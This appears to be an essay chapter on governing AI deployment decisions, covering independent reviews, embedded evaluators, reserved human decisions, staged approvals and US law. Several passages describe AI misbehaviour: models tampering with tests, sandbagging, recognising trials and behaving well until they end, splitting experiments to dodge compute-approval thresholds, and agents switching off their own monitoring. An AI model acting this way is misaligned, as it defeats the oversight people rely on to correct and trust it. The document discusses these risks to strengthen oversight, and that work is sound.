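Rerunning the tests themselves is different, because a model doesn't behave identically each time. By chance alone, a second set of 4,000 runs might produce anywhere from 0 to 8 cases of tampering, but 12 or more would be hard to explain that way. If the true number was around 60, new runs would make this obvious, as long as the team didn't reuse the company's monitor.

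These tests require far more access than reading a report does. The independent team would need the original records, the test environments, the exact version of the model and enough computing power to run it. It would also need a complete list of the analyses, including any the company ran but left out, and it would have to choose the sample itself. A sample from material that an AI system has already selected can't reveal what that system overlooked, which was the weakness of Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations.

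Outside reviewers have seldom had this much access. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic showed METR and an internal stress-testing team all the text it had removed from the public version. This let them assess the whole argument, which isn't the same as repeating the analyses behind it. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway through a more extensive assessment in 2026.

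Some evidence can't be rerun. Anthropic judged in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An independent team could recount the answers, but it would still have only the opinions of 16 Anthropic employees. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

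## Independent reviewers, reserved decisions and limits on what is approved

An audit or a rerun can show the five members that page 23 is wrong, but that helps only if they can still reject the deployment. This may be hard by the day of the vote, because engineers have planned their next quarter around the new model, the draft already recommends deployment, and the agents have spent far longer on the case for it than anyone has spent on the case against. A company that wants refusal to remain possible has to decide well before the meeting who else reviews the evidence, which decisions stay with people, and how much a single vote can approve.

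### Six reviewers and a published safety case

*Safety cases* for AI models rarely get a thorough reading from people with no stake in them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one that did. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to DeepMind, a model that pursued hidden aims could cause severe harm ($H$) only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans ($S$) and enough awareness of its own situation ($A$). Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so it could not cause such harm:

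$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In two such cases, the harmful change went through ordinary channels under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

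These examples count against DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, which DeepMind had supported with little more than an analogy. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because both were accidents and don't show that a model with bad aims could get a harmful change accepted without hiding its purpose. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

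Their questions about scope are easier to transfer to the committee's 40 pages:

- What counts as severe harm? DeepMind had not defined it, so the reviewers had to supply a definition.
- What exactly is the system? It could be the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards.
- Where will it run? "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.
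- When does the argument stop being valid? DeepMind gave no date, although developers work to improve some of the very abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

The reviewers also independently worked out how the model could cause harm and compared the results with DeepMind's theory. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, listed every doubt that could defeat a step, and then criticised each other's lists. Finally, the team developed its three most promising counter-cases, which are structured arguments for a different conclusion. The committee could commission a counter-case, because someone assigned to argue that the model is unsafe will read page 23 differently from someone checking its sentences for accuracy.

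DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and commented on a draft at the end, but the reviewers worked mostly from public documents. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be in what DeepMind published rather than in what it knew. They couldn't tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release the model. Google had been offering the model for about a year when the review appeared, so no finding could have delayed the release.

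Even with better access, outside reviews can still come too late. METR (2026) saw an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, but the model was released in February and METR published its review in March. Companies also train models faster than outsiders can review them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A three-month review that began when the first model was ready would have ended at about the time the third was finished.

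### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could start earlier because they work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's, and can watch a model during training. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outsiders similar access.

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

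On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its clients.

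Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator paid directly can still be useful. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to published standards and can lose their licences. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that Accenture will work with other AI developers as well, which makes it less dependent on any one of them but also gives it a reason to keep the whole industry content.

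METR takes no money from AI companies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

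| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly dispute |
| Third (METR) | Nearly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. This is a real concession, since Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. But the companies still choose who reviews them, and the announced terms don't give any evaluator the power to delay a deployment. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' placement of inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison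 makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank inspectors report to an authority that can give the bank orders.

An evaluator with this access could read the 4,000 records, and she might learn from informal conversation that two engineers think the test environments are too easy to recognise. She would then have the data and the skill to judge it, as a drug regulator does, but not the power to refuse approval. The company could give her part of that power by adopting two rules: the committee may not vote until it has her written opinion, and if she objects, the vote is delayed four weeks and the question goes to the board. The company would still make the decision, but it could no longer override her quietly. A full veto would make her the approver, and someone would then have to assess her judgement.

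### What METR saw and what the public can see

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that reviewers with access can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed employees and saw training and computing data and the scores of unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this project was separate from the embedded evaluations and had begun well before them.

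METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

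Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR says it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say that redacted material had mattered to those conclusions. It also added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

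Redaction doesn't always have this effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The redactions in November mattered more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second group of readers is especially valuable when evidence is this ambiguous, and the redactions prevented one from examining it.

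McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious reason, but also a convenient one for a company with commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. The EU Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets in credit scoring would work here too. An authority would see the disputed material in confidence and decide what must be disclosed.

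The committee is better informed than the public because its members could read METR's findings without redactions. The redactions mostly make the committee less accountable, because if its five members approve a deployment based on such an assessment, hardly anyone outside the company can question their grounds.

The assessment also raised the question of who decides whether a company has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of progress by AI, which the company has said it may soon meet. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Although she can say so publicly, Anthropic makes the decision because it applies its own policy.

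### Reviewers who also use AI

Outside reviewers, like the company, need AI because there is too much to read. In 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. METR also gained confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, so its judgement relied on both an AI system's reading and the word of the company under review.

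METR depended on AI even more in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, where agents running on an OpenAI model did most of the reading. AI companies also give METR free use of their models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. So outside reviewers depend on AI too. They can still make that dependence less dangerous than the company's own by choosing a model from a different developer, which is more likely to make different mistakes, and by reading a random sample of records that they draw themselves.

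If an outside reviewer uses the company's monitor to read records that the company's agents selected, she adds very little independent scrutiny. The committee should therefore ask any outside reviewer which models she used, who chose the records, and how many of the records a person read.

### Decisions reserved for people

People still make the large go/no-go decisions at AI companies, but this current practice doesn't bind anyone. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions companies would reserve for people however capable their agents became. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", without naming them.

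Pistillo and colleagues want each company to publish a list of decisions reserved for people. Their candidates include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, building further on a particular version of a model, retiring a model, and weakening the oversight of agents. The last probably deserves the most protection. If an agent could approve switching off its own monitoring, people would still make the other decisions, but with evidence they had no reason to trust.

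A list of decisions reserved for people can fail even if everyone follows its wording. If a rule requires human approval for any experiment that uses more than 1,000 hours of computing time, an agent with no limit on its total computing time could run twelve experiments of 900 hours each and learn as much as from one large run that nobody would have approved. Limits on agents' total computing time are harder to evade in this way. Similarly, software that blocks forbidden actions stops only what somebody has defined as risky, and users can often change the definitions. Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies disclose every case in which an agent made a decision that belonged to a human.

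In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which would put a decision point well ahead of deployment. An earlier decision is useful because a company can more easily refuse before it has spent the money and built its plans around the finished model. Agents can also do damage during training.

The proposal fits a criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries without its most important feature, which is that engineers start it when they begin designing a system and update it until they scrap the system. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe draws on choices made throughout its design, and tests before release are only one part of it. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe because nobody found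 anything wrong with it.

A safety case for continuing a training run has to rely on forecasts, though, because nobody can test the finished model yet. Its reviewers would be judging predictions about abilities that may appear suddenly. Each extra decision point also needs people with time to study it. Without them, the requirement would produce more of what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", documents written to confirm a decision somebody has already made.

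### Approving less

When the evidence is too weak for what a committee is asked to approve, the committee usually requests more documentation. But Hill points out that a long report can retain most of the information and still obscure the conditions on which its recommendation depends. The committee can instead approve something that needs less support.

Let $p$ be the members' estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe, $B$ the benefit of deploying it if it is safe, and $L$ the loss if it isn't. Deployment is worthwhile if $(1-p)B > pL$, which means

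$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

With invented values, full deployment and a small trial compare like this:

| | Benefit if safe | Loss if unsafe | Highest acceptable chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Three-week trial with one team | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |

If the members put the chance at 5%, they should refuse full deployment but can justify the trial. Another 60 pages would change this only if those pages contained evidence that would have looked different had the model been unsafe.

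The trial also produces evidence. Suppose it never raises a false alarm and would expose an unsafe model 90% of the time. After three weeks without an alarm, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 5% to about 0.5%, which is low enough for full deployment. But some unsafe models may recognise a trial and behave well until it ends. If the trial would expose an unsafe model only half the time, the chance falls only to 2.6%, and the members should still reject full deployment.

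This reasoning assumes that the loss of 4.5 is realistic. A model that can reach stored passwords or a successor's training data could do lasting harm in an afternoon, so shortening the trial to three weeks would hardly help. The size of a step depends mainly on what the model can access. The committee's limits should therefore specify which systems the model can enter, how much computing time it can use, whether it can start further agents, and whether it has access to training runs or safety tests.

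Small steps can also add up to a deployment that nobody approved. If the members extend the trial to one more team every three weeks, each extension looks minor, but within a year every team is using the model. The members can set a limit at the start, such as four teams, and treat any extension beyond it as a new proposal that has to meet the standard for full deployment.

### Expiry, withdrawal and pace

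If refusal is the default, the model stays switched off when the committee fails to meet or can't agree, so the people who want it deployed have to supply the evidence on time. An expiry date keeps refusal as the default after approval, because the approval lapses unless the members renew it. If it lapses, the model stops without anyone having to prove that something has gone wrong.

How long an approval should last depends on how fast its evidence goes out of date. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, a one-year approval now covers as much change as a two-year approval did before. An expiry date is not enough on its own, because a new model version, a new tool or a change to the monitor can undermine the evidence at any time. The committee could make the approval end early if any of these changes occurs.

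Short approvals use up the committee's time, however. If it can study $C$ proposals properly in a year and each approval lasts $T$ years, the number of deployments it can keep under proper review is at most

$$N = C \times T$$

The committee in the earlier example could manage five studies a year. It can therefore oversee five deployments if approvals last a year, but only one if they last three months, because that deployment would use four of the five studies. A company that wants more deployments has to accept longer approvals, find more qualified reviewers or let renewals become a formality. It is better to make that choice openly, by setting $N$ in advance and making the sixth proposal wait.

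A named person should also have the power to withdraw approval between renewals, acting alone, even at night, and on no more than a suspicion. Only the full committee should be able to switch the model back on. If that person is wrong, the company loses a few days, so withdrawing approval should require much less evidence than granting it.

This power weakens as the company comes to rely on the model. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Someone who could stop a large part of that work with one message might hesitate, and the staff who know how to manage without the agents might have left. The company could rehearse a shutdown by switching the model off for a day every few months. If these rehearsals become impossible to schedule, the approval is no longer revocable in practice, and the members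 should know that before they renew it.

### Rivals who check less

All these limits slow work down, so a company that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to push people out of the process altogether. As AI speeds up everything else, steps that wait for a person take up a growing share of the total time. Anthropic reports that waiting for human input takes up around 80% of the time in Claude's sessions. Without that wait, the sessions would take about a fifth as long.

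Most of those waits are probably for small questions or for people who are briefly away, and few can involve a decision as large as the committee's. Reserving five decisions a year causes much less delay. Even if the company stopped all its research for two weeks for each one, it would lose ten weeks out of 52. At double the old speed, it would still make about 1.6 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

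But companies compare themselves with one another, not with their own past. A model that helps to build its successor may give whoever deploys it first a growing lead, so a ten-week delay could matter more than we would expect from the arithmetic. A careful company that falls far behind also loses influence over what the leading models are like. This is the best argument against one company slowing down alone, and it is a reason for Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together. It is a weaker argument for giving up the checks, because a company gains nothing it should want by deploying an unsafe model first.

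### What the law requires

Laws can put the same limits on every competitor, at least within a jurisdiction. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the model for most such laws in the United States. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify companies' claims. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

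Under SB 53, the company might therefore send the state a summary of its 40 pages, perhaps weeks after the committee's vote. The deployment does not need state approval, and the law gives officials no right to inspect the 4,000 records beforehand.

California legislation has since addressed the reviewers themselves. SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, concerns independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would assess AI companies. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Registration could help a company or a court recognise a qualified auditor, but it doesn't determine what the auditor gets to see.

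New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 adopt frameworks similar to California's SB 53. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to SB 53.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The five members could answer to that committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Pistillo and colleagues count both the accord and SB 813 among measures that largely do not require companies to involve government assessors or embedded evaluators when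 they hand decisions over to AI.

Two bills before Congress, both introduced in the House in July 2026, would create emergency powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Because these powers are for grave emergencies, an official would most likely use them to stop a deployment that had already gone wrong. They would do little to help a committee still deciding whether to approve one.
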